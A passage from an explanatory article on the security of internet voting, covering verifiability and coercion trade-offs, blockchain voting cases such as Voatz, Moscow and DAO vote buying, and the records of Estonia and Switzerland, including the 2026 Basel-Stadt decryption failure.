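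Nine of the 92 people who made a fake credential failed to vote with their real one. One had thrown the real credential away. The others had marked their envelopes clearly, and the researchers couldn't establish what went wrong, though they suggest that a participant might have been treating the researcher as the coercer. In a real election, these people would not have found out that their votes didn't count, because any warning to them would also alert a coercer. Counting these mistakes as failures, 83% of participants completed the whole process correctly. The session lasted about half an hour, so it can't show how many people would remember their pen marks two years later.

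That success rate is still higher than in an earlier experiment with 37 people, where 60% succeeded with Helios and 50% with Scantegrity II, a checkable system for polling stations. The comparison is only rough because people did different tasks in the two studies. An internal NIST document recommends a rate of 98%.

### What the impossibility proofs rule out

In *On Some Incompatible Properties of Voting Schemes*, Chevallier-Mames, Fouque and colleagues (2010) proved two limits on how far a voting system's design can avoid the conflict between checking and secrecy. Both apply to reasonably efficient systems that publish a list of who voted and the number of votes for each candidate.

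They first showed that such a system cannot have both a count that anyone can verify and votes that stay secret from an attacker with unlimited computing power, unless every registered voter votes. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla vote, and the official total is two yes votes. The attacker can remove Ann's ballot from the public record and search for a total that would pass the public check for Ben and Carla alone. If that total is one yes, Ann voted yes. This fails if the rules require everyone to vote, because a record without her ballot would be invalid.

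The other proof shows that a system cannot have both a count that anyone can verify and receipt-freeness, meaning that voters cannot prove how they voted, unless the voters or the authorities have a private channel. If a coercer can see everything that passes between Ann's phone and the authority, he is missing only her vote and her random number. She can tell him both, and he can check them by redoing the calculation.

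Neither proof shows that secure online voting is impossible. Few attackers have unlimited computing power, and ordinary encryption protects votes as long as nobody can solve the mathematical problem behind it. But an authority can't take back ballots it has published, and somebody may be able to decrypt them in thirty years. Pointcheval (2024) argues that publishing encrypted votes with a link to the voters rules out long-term privacy, and points to other techniques that hide the votes perfectly. The proof about receipts matters most for systems that people can join and use entirely from home, since a polling booth is a private channel, and so is TRIP's registration booth.

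Checking and secrecy can also support each other. Cortier and Lallemand proved that a system cannot keep votes private if voters cannot check that their own ballots count. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Carla are the only voters, and an intruder changes Ben's and Carla's votes to "no" unnoticed. If the published total shows one "yes", the intruder knows that Ann cast it.

### How many people need to check?

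Suppose a share *v* of voters check their ballots, and an attacker changes *k* votes without knowing who will check. Each changed vote goes unnoticed with probability 1 − *v*, and all of them go unnoticed with probability (1 − *v*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one person notices is 1 − (1 − *v*)ᵏ. If 1% of voters check and the attacker changes 100 votes, that chance is about 63%.

| Changed votes | Chance that someone notices if 0.1% check | Chance that someone notices if 1% check | Expected complaints if 1% check |
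|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 1 |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | 3 |
| 1,600 | 80% | over 99.9% | 16 |

The last row is roughly the number of votes an attacker would have needed to change the result in the closest seat in New South Wales in 2015. So an attacker who steals enough votes to change a result will probably be noticed, even if very few people check.

Measured checking rates are low but mostly above 1%. In an experiment with machines that print a marked ballot, 6.6% of participants told the staff that the machine had printed the wrong choice, and 12.9% did when someone first asked whether they had reviewed the ballot. The groups were small, around 30 people each. The TRIP researchers secretly rigged the kiosk for some participants, so that it used the procedure for fake credentials to print a supposedly real one. Three out of 30 people reported this, compared with 14 out of 30 among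 those whose instruction video had warned about hacked kiosks. At the lower rate, if someone stole credentials from 50 voters, there would be only about a 0.5% chance that none of them reported it.

These experiments probably overstate how well online voters would check their votes. The participants only had to look at a piece of paper or follow some steps in order, while a strong online check needs a second device. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can't predict who will check. Malware might avoid likely checkers fairly well, for instance by leaving alone any phone whose owner has used the checking website before.

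### Complaints without proof

Voters' complaints may not reveal an attack, because honest mistakes can produce just as many. Suppose 660 of the 66,000 people who voted in New South Wales while the 2015 system was vulnerable, or 1%, had checked their votes. An attacker who changed 1,600 votes would have produced about 16 complaints. But there would also have been about 16 complaints without any attack if one in forty of those 660 people had misremembered their choice or misread the screen. Confusion on this scale is plausible, since about 8% of people who used a working kiosk in the TRIP study said afterwards that they had noticed something odd.

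An official who receives 16 complaints has no good options. If she cancels the election, any 16 people who dislike the result of the next one could get it canceled by filing false complaints. If she ignores the complaints, she may be certifying a stolen election. She can order an investigation, but the malware may have deleted itself, and the votes it changed cannot be recovered if the voters didn't check them.

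Ann lacks dispute resolution, a way to establish who is right when a participant says that the system altered or lost their input. The authority could settle some disputes by signing a receipt for each encrypted ballot it accepts. If Ann's ballot then went missing from the public list, she could prove it. But the receipt wouldn't help if her phone encrypted a no after she pressed yes, because the mathematics can show what the phone encrypted but not what she pressed. A voter who marks a paper ballot with a pen doesn't have this problem, because her own mark is the record. *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting* argues that voting systems should aim for accountability, which means that people can identify who misbehaved as well as detect a wrong result.

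Dispute resolution is one of five objections that the Princeton CITP signatories raise to end-to-end verifiable internet voting. They say that every known system suffers from at least one of the five. The other objections are that malware can make the checking app display a false result; that the checking app must therefore be separate from the voting app, and few people will bother to use it; that receipt-free systems are complicated and counterintuitive; and that the best known designs let people check only the votes they will discard.

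The signatories conclude that if hardly anyone uses the checker, it is "largely ineffective". This seems too strong for detecting a problem, as the calculation above suggests, but it is right about recovering the correct result. Even if 5% of voters checked and all of them told the truth, officials would know that something was wrong without knowing who had won.

### The argument over VoteSecure

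VoteSecure began in July 2024, when Tusk Philanthropies paid Free & Fair to develop the cryptography for digital absentee voting in American elections, according to Free & Fair's *Releasing VoteSecure*. Kiniry and Zimmerman compare it to a car engine, since a vendor would have to build the rest of the system, including the voting app, identity checks, servers and procedures for handling failed checks. Free Speech For People's *Misleading claims from Bradley Tusk and Mobile Voting Project* (2026) accuses Tusk, the philanthropist behind the project, of promoting it as a finished voting app. Haines and Rose (2026), in *Verified but Not Secure*, warn that verifiable systems in real use don't always provide the guarantees of their audited core.

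VoteSecure departs from the Benaloh challenge by letting a voter check her encrypted ballot on a second device and then cast that same ballot. This is much easier to understand than checking a ballot and throwing it away. But the signatories point out that the second device will often be a PC, on which she could install a program that extracts the random numbers and then take part in automated vote selling.

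Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist who later signed the joint statement, criticised the design in a December 2025 CITP Blog post, *Mobile Voting Project's vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps*. He argued that few voters would check, that officials would have no way to handle complaints, and that malware could corrupt the voting app and the checking app together. Free & Fair's own threat model lists unresolved disputes and hacked phones as "Out of Scope".

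Tusk answered on the radio network NPR that jurisdictions want to handle disputes in different ways, so vendors can build whichever method a client prefers. Appel replied that no known method works. Tusk also conceded the risk of malware, but said that polling places and postal votes go wrong all the time and that critics were asking for perfection. Appel said that officials can usually measure and repair the damage from a lost crate of ballots but can't do so after an invisible hack.

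Tusk's point about imperfect alternatives is stronger for some voters than for others. Some American military and overseas voters already return their ballots by email, with no way to check anything, and VoteSecure would probably be an improvement for them. It would be a much worse choice for somebody who could walk to a polling station.

In January 2026 Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira described a clash attack on VoteSecure, in which several voters unknowingly receive the same tracking code. If Ann and Carla both vote yes, corrupt software could give both of them the code for a single encrypted ballot. Each looks it up, finds a yes vote on the public list and is satisfied, while the attacker replaces the other yes vote with a no. Ann and Carla would discover this only by comparing codes. Kiniry and Zimmerman say they have since corrected three issues that independent researchers found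 in the early releases, presumably including this one. They also say that nobody has used VoteSecure in a public election.

The developers say their software gives software independence only if the vendor builds it in correctly and if voters and auditors carry out the checks, which are voluntary. In their reply to the critics, they said they shared the goals of election integrity and resistance to coercion but differed over "what is achievable—and meaningful—in unsupervised voting environments". The signatories read this as an admission that the criticisms are accurate and that the developers know no better way. It may also be a judgement about priorities. Nobody can guarantee privacy to someone voting at home, so a designer might reasonably prefer a check that voters will use to one that protects them perfectly from vote buyers.

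## Did blockchains solve any of this?

Every verifiable voting system needs a public list of encrypted ballots that looks the same to everyone and that nobody can secretly edit. Blockchains are good at keeping such lists, so several companies and governments have tried to run elections on them.

A blockchain is a list of records that many computers keep jointly, adding new entries to the end in blocks. Each block includes a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the previous block's contents, so altering an old entry breaks every later fingerprint. The computers follow a shared procedure to agree on the next block, so users don't have to trust any one of them. Anyone can join Bitcoin's network, and its list stays reliable as long as the computers that follow the rules have most of the computing power. In a permissioned blockchain, an organiser chooses who runs the computers, and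 the list typically stays reliable even if up to a third of the computers cheat.

None of this affects what happens before an entry reaches the list. If malware on Ann's phone turns her yes into a no, the blockchain will preserve the no. It also doesn't show whether Ann is a real voter, or whether her husband was standing behind her as she voted. Some networks, such as Idena, do have checks meant to ensure that each account belongs to a different person.

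### Coins as votes

Park and colleagues use a simple design to show the problems with blockchain voting. The election authority sends one digital coin to each registered voter. Voters send their coins to the candidates they choose, and anyone can count the coins after the deadline.

A blockchain's list of transactions is public, so a voter who votes by sending a coin can prove to a vote buyer where it went. Public blockchains also have limited capacity and charge fees that rise with demand, so a rich attacker could flood the network with junk transactions until some voters miss the deadline. If the owners of most of the computing power collude, they can leave out particular voters or show different lists to different people. Attackers have rewritten the records of several smaller cryptocurrencies.

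Each voter also needs a secret key to spend her coin. If Ann loses the key, she can't vote, and a thief who steals it can vote as her without anyone noticing. In *Surprise, blockchains won't fix Internet voting* (2023), the security engineer Eric Rescorla points to Changpeng Zhao, then head of the exchange Binance, who called for blockchain voting in 2020. Two years later, Zhao said that 99% of people who held their own cryptocurrency would end up losing it.

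A permissioned blockchain avoids the fees, but it has fewer computers, often running the same software, so one flaw could affect them all. Voters can check their votes only if they can read its list, but then they can also prove how they voted. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide the contents of each entry, but they don't stop voters from revealing their votes in order to sell them. The proofs are also hard to program correctly. In 2018 researchers found a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that would have let someone create counterfeit coins undetectably. In an election that used coins as votes, counterfeit coins would be fake votes.

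Blockchains are also slow to repair. The New South Wales commission could remove a dangerous script from its voting page within a day, but every operator of a blockchain has to install a fix separately. In 2020, 27% of the Bitcoin network was still vulnerable to a flaw disclosed in 2018. The people who run the network must also agree on changes, and they don't answer to the election authority. Even with a blockchain, voters must trust that authority to decide who can vote and who can stand. Park and colleagues conclude that a blockchain could at most serve as the public list inside a larger voting system, and that an ordinary database would do that job more simply.

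### Voatz

Voatz, a Boston company, made the first internet voting app used in American federal elections. West Virginia offered it to some absentee voters in the 2018 midterms, and officials in Denver, Utah County and two Oregon counties later tried it. The company said it stored votes on a permissioned blockchain, which ran on 32 computers in Amazon and Microsoft data centres. It declined to publish a detailed design. After a University of Michigan researcher examined the app in 2018, Voatz reported the incident to the authorities, and the FBI investigated.

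Specter, Koppel and Weitzner took apart the Android app for *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain* (2020) and ran it against a server they wrote themselves. They assumed, in the blockchain's favor, that it recorded every message between phone and server and that nobody could alter the record.

The app relied on a commercial malware scanner that could be disabled with four lines of code. An attacker who controlled the phone could then change the vote while the screen showed the voter's own choice. The app also kept the voter's login details and voting history in a file locked with an eight-digit PIN, which a laptop could guess in about two days. Someone who could only watch the network traffic might also learn the vote, because the app sent the chosen candidate's full description with the ballot, and a longer description produced a longer encrypted message.

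The server was the most serious problem for the blockchain claim. The phone sent each vote to an ordinary company server, which could change it before passing it on. Because the phone did not sign the vote, the blockchain would hold no trace of the change. The researchers found no sign that the app ever checked anything on a blockchain, and its vote-verification function displayed a message that it was "not yet supported". Observers of Denver's 2019 audit reported that auditors mainly compared a PDF of each ballot, generated by the server, with the matching blockchain entry. A server that had changed the vote could have made the two match. Voters also received receipts by email, but Voatz sent those too, so they were not an independent check.

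Voatz published a rebuttal. But the company and Tusk Philanthropies, which had helped pay for the pilots and later funded VoteSecure, had already hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the source code. *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (2020) confirmed the MIT findings and listed 79 problems, a third of them high severity. One was that the system couldn't track the commands its administrators issued. When the firm rechecked the 48 technical problems in late February 2020, Voatz had fully fixed eight.

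### Moscow

Moscow's city government built its own online voting system for the September 2019 city parliament election and offered it in three of 45 districts. The system stored encrypted ballots on a permissioned version of Ethereum, a blockchain that can also run programs. In July the city published some of the code and challenged the public to decrypt sample votes within 12 hours, the length of the voting day.

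Moscow's system used the same kind of encryption as the three-vote election above, which is secure only if the numbers are very large. Its numbers had fewer than 256 bits, or about 77 digits, and mathematicians had broken numbers of that size in the 1990s. Gaudry and Golovnev (2019), in *Breaking the Encryption Scheme of the Moscow Internet Voting System*, recovered the three secret keys on an ordinary PC in 425, 507 and 314 seconds. The designers had encrypted each vote three times, perhaps to make up for the short keys. But an attacker can work on all three keys at once, so recovering them on three PCs would take under nine minutes.

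The city switched to a single 1,024-bit key, which nobody could plausibly break in 12 hours, but the new version leaked information in another way. In the arithmetic of the three-vote election, 13 is the remainder of a square, because 6² is 36, which leaves 13 after division by 23. No square leaves 22. The masks that hide the votes are always remainders of squares. Suppose the phones multiplied the mask by 5 for a yes, instead of by 2. Since 5 is not the remainder of a square, every yes would give itself away:

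| Voter | Vote | Mask | Second published number | Remainder of a square? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | 9 | 22 | no |
| Ben | no | 13 | 13 | yes |
| Carla | yes | 2 | 10 | no |

A computer can run this test almost instantly on much larger numbers. In Moscow each candidate had a random ID number, and roughly half of such numbers pass the test. In a race between two strong candidates, if one's number passed and the other's failed, an observer could have read most of the votes. The city fixed this flaw in the published code two days before the election.

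Gaudry and Golovnev think the blockchain may have caused the first mistake, the short keys, but they can't be sure. The original design decrypted the votes in a program on Ethereum, whose programming language handles whole numbers only up to 256 bits, and the code checked that the keys fit within that limit. When the designers lengthened the keys, they moved decryption off the blockchain because they had no time to write code for larger numbers.

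After the polls closed, the city posted the secret key so that anyone could check the count. A few hours later it cut off public access to the blockchain, apparently because of bad press about privacy and coercion. Journalists at the news site Meduza had already saved a copy of the data, which preserved the evidence as the blockchain was supposed to. They decrypted 9,810 ballots. In one district, fewer than 100 votes separated the top two candidates.

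### Programs that buy votes

Some organisations use a blockchain to vote on their own affairs. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that governs itself through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out when a condition is met. Members usually get one vote for each token they own.

If votes are public, a smart contract can hold a vote buyer's money, check how the seller voted and then pay her, so neither has to trust the other. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) cites a marketplace called Votium as an active example.

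In April 2025 a buyer paid about $10,000 on a site called LobbyFi for 19.3 million votes in the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million. The buyer was backing a candidate for a committee that would oversee the DAO's operating company. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's account in *DAO Discussion*, a similar number of votes on an earlier proposal had sold for about $130 at the same exchange rate. LobbyFi priced the committee votes at 5 ETH, Ethereum's currency, after estimating that a seat was worth about 66 ETH in pay and bonuses.

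The candidate, who said they had not asked for the votes, didn't win. The purchase was public, and some members responded by voting strategically for other candidates. The foundation wanted to discourage vote buying, but many members replied that a ban would only lead people to do it secretly. They were probably right that a ban would be hard to enforce. *Liquefaction* (2024) presents a working "Dark DAO" that buys votes privately, pays a seller only if she hands over control of her vote, and prevents her from overriding the vote afterwards.

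Buying votes in a DAO is less shocking than in a public election, because members can already buy as many voting tokens as they want. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, also points out that a few holders often control most of the votes, so a briber may need to pay only a few people. But the same payment programs could work in a public election if voters could prove how they voted, as Helios voters can.

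### A public bulletin board

The best argument for blockchains is a more modest one, that they could hold a verifiable system's public list of ballots, known as a bulletin board. If officials run the list as a website, they could show Ann a copy that includes her ballot and everyone else a copy that doesn't. Her check would succeed, but her vote wouldn't count. A public blockchain would make this very difficult, and officials couldn't switch it off as Moscow did. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has defended this use.

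Rescorla replies that election data need much less protection than money. A currency needs a shared list because a valid signature on a payment doesn't show whether the owner has already spent the same coin. Encrypted ballots carry voters' signatures, and the shuffling and decryption come with proofs, so anyone can check the data wherever they are stored. Neither the data nor a blockchain can show whether officials left out a ballot, so voters need time to look for their ballots and a way to challenge omissions.

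The website trick is also hard to carry out. Officials would have to recognise Ann whenever she checked, even if she voted on her phone and looked on a laptop, and the totals on her copy wouldn't match the official result. Officials can rule it out by publishing a hash of the whole list in newspapers or on television. Anyone can calculate the hash of their own copy and compare it with the published one.

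This answer seems right for countries with a free press. A public blockchain could be more useful where a government can stop newspapers from printing the hash, but such a government would probably also control the list of voters.

### Testing a 2026 design

DroomDroom's promotional article *Democracy's Next Upgrade* said that Peru would pilot blockchain voting in its April 2026 general election. But in December 2025 the elections board ruled out digital voting for that election after its own audit found problems that officials couldn't fix in time, according to Andina's *JNE concludes digital voting will not be implemented for 2026 General Elections*.

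DAVINCI, from a project called Vocdoni, is a more carefully designed proposal, whose technical description was last updated in March 2026. Ann's phone encrypts her vote and sends it to one of several independent operators, called sequencers. The sequencer checks a batch of ballots and posts a proof on Ethereum that it followed the rules. Vocdoni's *From blockchain voting to cryptographic voting* emphasises that these proofs establish the tally, so the result doesn't depend on agreement among the blockchain's computers. Several key holders jointly decrypt only the total.

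The sequencer also re-encrypts each ballot to prevent vote selling. It could multiply Ann's numbers from the three-vote election, 8 and 18, by a fresh encryption of a no, 2 and 6, to get 16 and 16. A no counts as zero, so her vote is still a yes. But her secret number, 3, no longer matches the published pair, so she can't use it as a receipt. She can also re-vote, as in Estonia.

DAVINCI handles several of the problems with using coins as votes. Voters pay no fees, their choices stay encrypted and selling a vote is harder. But the unfinished security section of its description doesn't discuss malware on the phone. Ann can use a code to confirm that the record includes her vote, but not that her phone encrypted the right choice. The organiser also supplies the list of eligible voters and could add invented ones, whose ballots would pass every check. Other blockchain designs depend on the authority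 too. *SmartphoneDemocracy* (2025) describes zkVoting, which uses fake credentials but assumes that the office issuing them is honest.

Some forms of coercion also remain. DAVINCI reveals who has voted, so an employer could order staff to abstain and check that they did. A vote buyer who ran a sequencer could tell sellers to use it, and would then know how the sequencer had re-encrypted their ballots. The Dark DAO's method of preventing a seller from overriding her vote might also defeat re-voting.

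Each voter needs an Ethereum key, which she could lose. Nobody can alter a smart contract once it is running on Ethereum, so a flaw that appeared during an election could be very hard to fix. Holders of the project's token can influence upgrades, so vote buyers could target the voting system's rules. Ethereum also deletes the bulky ballot data after about 18 days, so part of the record is lost unless somebody else stores it.

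### Permanent records of bad input

If somebody corrupts a vote before it reaches a blockchain, the blockchain will preserve the corrupted vote. StateScoop reported that Screven County, Georgia, had recorded its election results on Bitcoin's blockchain. This lets people detect later changes to the published figures, but if the county had miscounted, the blockchain would preserve the wrong total too.

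A permanent record could still be useful in a public consultation. If a council published a hash of the full list of comments on the closing date, it couldn't secretly delete an awkward one afterwards. Publishing the hash in a newspaper would work as well as putting it on a blockchain. But the hash wouldn't show whether real people wrote the comments, whether an AI assistant had changed somebody's meaning, or whether the final summary was fair. If a company submitted 10,000 fake comments, the council would have a permanent record of support that never existed, and officials might trust it more because nobody could alter it.

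Putting the comments themselves on a blockchain would also be risky, because people include home addresses or complain about their employers and may later want their words removed. The council could store only hashes, but it would have to add a random number to each comment before hashing it so that nobody could confirm a guess at a short comment.

Similar problems arise when an oversight body votes on a public ledger. *A Lightweight Ethereum Voting Prototype for Hospital Ethics Committees* (2026) describes a system that records members' votes under pseudonyms and gives them receipts. The paper states that the system doesn't provide secret voting. On a committee of eight, colleagues could probably guess who was behind each pseudonym, and a member under pressure from the hospital's management might have to show how she voted.

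## Why do Estonia and Switzerland still vote online?

Swiss citizens who live abroad depend on the post to vote, but their voting papers often arrive late or never, mostly overseas, according to the *Factsheet* (2024) of ASO, the organisation that represents them. The problem is worse in the second round of an election, because little time remains to send out new papers, as Neuchâtel's chancellor, Séverine Despland, explained in La Télé's *Vote électronique à Neuchâtel* (2026). In the federal vote of September 2026, 22% of Basel-Stadt's voters abroad took part, compared with 50% of its electorate overall, according to Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Schlussresultat der eidgenössischen und kantonalen Abstimmung vom 27. September 2026* (2026). Late papers probably explain only part of that gap, since people who left decades ago may also have lost interest.

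Disabled voters have a similar claim, because a voting website can work with a blind voter's own screen reader. Vision Australia spoke up for them when iVote closed.

Supporters also argue that online voting adds little risk of coercion in Switzerland, where people can already vote by post. In the same September vote, 96.3% of Basel-Stadt's voters did so. A husband who could watch his wife vote on her phone can already watch her fill in a postal ballot. This argument is weaker in countries where most people still use a polling booth, and it doesn't address the concern that one online attacker can reach many more ballots.

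Overseas voters might not need full internet voting. In Duenas-Cid, Roenne and colleagues' *Electronic Voting* (2026), Adida, Caron and colleagues propose a compromise for American military bases. At a supervised polling place on the base, the voter makes a paper ballot, which goes home by post, and an encrypted electronic copy, which arrives at once. Officials use the copy for the preliminary count. Weeks later, they check a random sample of votes against the paper, and treat any copy whose paper ballot never arrived as untrustworthy. This keeps the paper evidence and gives the ballots more time to arrive, but it would not help a Swiss pensioner abroad who lives far from any such polling place.

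### Estonia

Estonia held its first binding online vote in 2005 and had offered online voting in 15 nationwide elections by the end of 2025. About 51% of voters in the March 2023 parliamentary election voted online, the first time a majority had done so. In the 2024 European election the share was about 42%.

Estonia's system relies on the national identity card, which carries a chip with two secret keys. The holder uses one to prove her identity and the other to make legally binding signatures. To vote, she opens a program on her computer, inserts her card and types a PIN. She chooses a candidate, the program encrypts her choice, and she signs the encrypted vote with a second PIN. Officials remove the signatures before they decrypt the votes, as they would open the outer envelope of a postal vote and set the sealed inner one aside. She can replace her vote by voting online again, and since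 2021 she can also cancel it by voting on paper on election day. A husband who watches her vote just before the online deadline would therefore still have to keep her away from the polling station to stop her changing it.

A phone app, introduced in 2013, lets a voter check that her computer encrypted the vote she chose. After she votes, the computer shows a QR code containing the secret random number. Her phone scans it, fetches the encrypted vote from the server and encrypts each candidate in turn with that number until the result matches. In the three-vote election, a phone given the random number 3 would get 8 and 18 for a yes and 8 and 9 for a no. She has half an hour to run the check. A vote buyer could do the same check, but she can vote again after he leaves. About one in twenty online voters uses the app.

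Drew Springall, J. Alex Halderman and colleagues tested an earlier version of Estonia's system in *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (2014). They watched officials run the October 2013 local elections, read the published server code and rebuilt the system in a laboratory. Officials had downloaded important software over unprotected connections and typed passwords in view of cameras. In the laboratory, malware on the voter's computer recorded her PINs, waited until the half hour for checking her vote was over and cast a replacement vote the next time she inserted her card. The team also planted malicious code on its copy of the server that counted the votes. At the time, outsiders had no way to check the real server's count, and the team urged Estonia to stop using the system.

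The National Electoral Committee replied that the designers had already allowed for such attacks, that nobody could feasibly carry them out in a real election, and that online voting was more secure than paper. The first claim may well be true, but knowing about an attack doesn't prevent it. Estonia did act on the criticism of the count. Since 2017 the system has produced a mathematical proof that lets auditors check that officials decrypted the votes correctly.

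*Individual Verifiability and Revoting in the Estonian Internet Voting System* (Pereira, 2022) describes a way around the phone app that voters use to check their votes. A malicious voting program casts the voter's real choice and then pretends to crash, so she votes again. The second time, it casts a different vote but shows her the barcode from the first one. Her phone finds the right candidate, but only the second vote counts. The attacker doesn't need to control her phone or any server. Estonia could defeat the attack by messaging voters whenever a new vote replaces an old one, but a coercer who reads a voter's messages would then learn that she had voted again. Tarvo Treier, in another paper in the volume edited by Duenas-Cid and colleagues, sees a similar threat in the identity system's transaction logs, because a coercer who makes a voter open her log might spot a later signature.

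One signatory of the Princeton CITP statement said that Estonia's system depends on everyone having an ID card and on the companies that issue the cards not having built in a backdoor. In 2017 researchers found an accidental flaw with a similar effect in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian cards. The flaw could let an attacker work out the cards' secret keys. The government still allowed online voting in that October's local elections, reasoning that an attack on many cards would cost too much, and suspended the affected certificates in November. The same signatory credits Estonia with long experience of Russian cyberattacks, which an American county office does not have.

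Years of online voting haven't settled the political argument over it in Estonia. In 2023 the nationalist party EKRE led among the early paper votes and fell behind when officials added the online ones. The Supreme Court rejected its complaints. A good explanation for the swing is that younger and more urban voters favour other parties and vote online more often, but the losers had no paper ballots for the online votes to recount.

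### The 2019 flaw in Switzerland

Switzerland has moved more slowly. *E-Voting*, published by the Federal Chancellery, which authorises each online federal vote, reports more than 300 trials in 15 cantons since 2004, always with a limited part of the electorate. In early 2019 Swiss Post, the national postal company, was preparing a new system built by the Spanish firm Scytl. Swiss Post published the code and invited hackers to attack the system for four weeks.

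People who read the code found the flaw. Like VoteSecure, the system shuffled the encrypted votes and produced a proof meant to show that the shuffle had not changed any of them. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague (2019) showed in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* that somebody running the shuffle could change votes and still produce a proof that passed.

The proof depends on commitments, which are numbers that fix a choice in advance without revealing it. For example, the shuffler could use the two published numbers from the three-vote election, 2 and 6. To commit to a 1, he picks a random number, say 3, calculates 2³ × 6 = 48, and publishes the remainder after division by 23, which is 2. Later he reveals the 1 and the 3, and anyone can redo the calculation. But 2⁹ leaves a remainder of 6, and a shuffler who knows this can add the 9 to his random number to get 12. Powers of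 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so 2¹² gives the same result as 2¹, which is 2. He can therefore claim that he committed to a 0 with the random number 1, and the calculation will give the right result.

With large numbers, nobody could find the link between the published numbers by trial, so commitments are safe if nobody already knows it. The Swiss system didn't require proof that nobody did. Swiss Post replied that an attacker would need control of its secured computers and help from several insiders. That is probably right about the difficulty, but the proof was meant to let the public check the result without trusting the insiders.

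The flaw affected only the new system, and the older one, used in four cantons, had no proof of this kind. Later that month, the same researchers found a flaw in the check on individual votes that did affect the older system. The Federal Chancellery's *Media releases* record that Swiss Post's system was unavailable for the May vote, and that in June the government gave up, for the time being, its plan to make online voting a regular way to vote.

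### The return

Switzerland's new rules took effect in July 2022 and allow only limited trials with fully verifiable systems. They require published code and have the government, not the supplier, commission the independent examinations. The first examinations found shortcomings, including failures on 24 of the 73 criteria checked for how Swiss Post ran the system, according to a report for the Federal Chancellery. Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau restarted trials in June 2023.

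Swiss voters can check their votes without the second device that Estonian voters need. Each voter receives a card by post with a different short code printed for each possible answer. When she chooses yes, the servers work out the code from her encrypted vote and the website shows it. Malware that has changed her yes to a no will receive the code for no, and can't display the code for yes because it exists only on paper. If the code on the screen doesn't match the one on her card, she doesn't confirm the vote and can use a paper ballot instead. This removes part of the problem of disputes, because she can protect her own vote without proving anything to officials. But she has to know the procedure, since malware could ask her to type in all the codes, and she has to trust whoever printed the card.

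In federal votes, a canton may offer online voting to at most 30% of its resident electorate. Voters abroad don't count towards this cap, and it doesn't apply to cantonal and local votes. Exempting these smaller votes seems backwards, since an attacker needs to alter fewer votes to change the result. In federal votes, the cap reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. About 222,000 people, 3.95% of the electorate, could vote online on 29 November 2026, according to La Télé's *Feu vert au vote électronique à Neuchâtel jusqu’en 2028* (2026). In 2020, Swiss voters approved new fighter jets by fewer than 9,000 votes, so switching about 4,500 would have reversed the result.

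Demand for online voting is real but moderate. RTN's *Vote électronique* (2026) reported that 51% of people in Neuchâtel who had registered to vote online did so on 29 November, and that turnout was higher than through the ordinary channels. The higher turnout probably partly reflects who registers, because people who take the trouble are likely to be keener voters.

### What happened in Basel-Stadt

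On 5 March 2026, three days before a federal vote, officials in Basel-Stadt were preparing for the count when they discovered that they might not be able to decrypt the online votes. They needed data stored on three USB sticks, which were locked with a code. The canton's spokesman, Marco Greiner, told the news service Swissinfo that the code was correct but every stick failed. IT experts could not fix them. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reported that about 10,300 citizens abroad had been entitled to vote online. The canton advised people to vote in person if they could, which was little help to most of those affected, and 2,048 votes went uncounted.

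Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), by a security researcher who ranks first in Swiss Post's programme of rewards for finding flaws, explains what was probably on the sticks. The key that decrypts the votes comes from passwords of 24 to 64 characters, which members of the canton's electoral board choose during setup and the software then wipes. Nobody could remember or guess such passwords, so the board would have stored them on the sticks. Without the passwords, the encrypted votes were undamaged but unreadable.

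Nobody has publicly explained why all three sticks failed. Reversemode doesn't believe that three could break at once by chance, and suspects that somebody with access to them entered wrong PINs until the sticks erased themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, but three sticks that one office bought, set up and stored together could share a fault, or a clerk could have made the same mistake with each. The public prosecutor's office opened a criminal investigation after its digital crime unit found signs that raised an "initial suspicion of electoral fraud", Swissinfo reported. The Federal Council, the national government, linked the failure to the canton's use of PIN-protected sticks and ruled out Swiss Post's system as the cause, according to La Télé's *Lucerne autorisée à tester le vote électronique jusqu'en novembre 2028* (2026). That finding is consistent with either an accident or sabotage.

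Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Interpellation Nr. 28* (2026), a question put to the cantonal parliament, states that the lost votes "certainly" did not decide any result. Its author's sister was among the voters affected. Basel-Stadt suspended its trial until the end of 2026, but the other cantons carried on. In April the Federal Chancellery judged a repeat very unlikely and authorised St Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau for the June vote, after the three cantons had reviewed their processes and added safeguards. Lucerne joined in September and Neuchâtel in November, so more people could vote online at the end of the year than before the failure.

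Independent examinations did not prevent the failure in Basel-Stadt. For the version of the software then in use, examiners checked the cantons against only the 27 requirements that the new release might affect, according to a report for the Federal Chancellery. That is a sensible way to review a software update, but it can miss problems in how a canton handles its USB sticks, which may not change when the software does. The cryptographers' association reran its election after losing a key, but Basel-Stadt's voters abroad lost their votes.

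### What a clean record shows

No one has shown that an attacker changed votes in an Estonian or Swiss election. How much this counts for depends on the chance that somebody would have noticed. Suppose that attackers changed votes in one election in ten, and that the elections were independent of one another:

| Chance of noticing an attack | Chance that 15 elections would all look clean |
|---|---|
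| 90% | 24% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 0% | 100% |

Fifteen elections with no detected attack are fairly good evidence that attacks are rarer than that if people would nearly always notice one, but almost no evidence if they would almost never notice. Most of the disagreement about Estonia is about how likely people are to notice. The phone app should make detection very likely, because 5% of voters checking would almost certainly expose an attacker who changed a thousand votes. Pereira's attack makes detection less likely, at least when the attacker is careful.

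The Swiss record also suggests that a voting system can have serious errors even if its votes run smoothly. Despland said that Neuchâtel used online voting in 56 votes without incident. The canton was using Swiss Post's old system when researchers found serious errors in it in 2019, so some of those votes ran on a system that the government would no longer allow. Still, a long record shows that officials can run the system, that ordinary voters can use it, and that crude attacks have failed or never came. By 2021, New South Wales did not have such a record.

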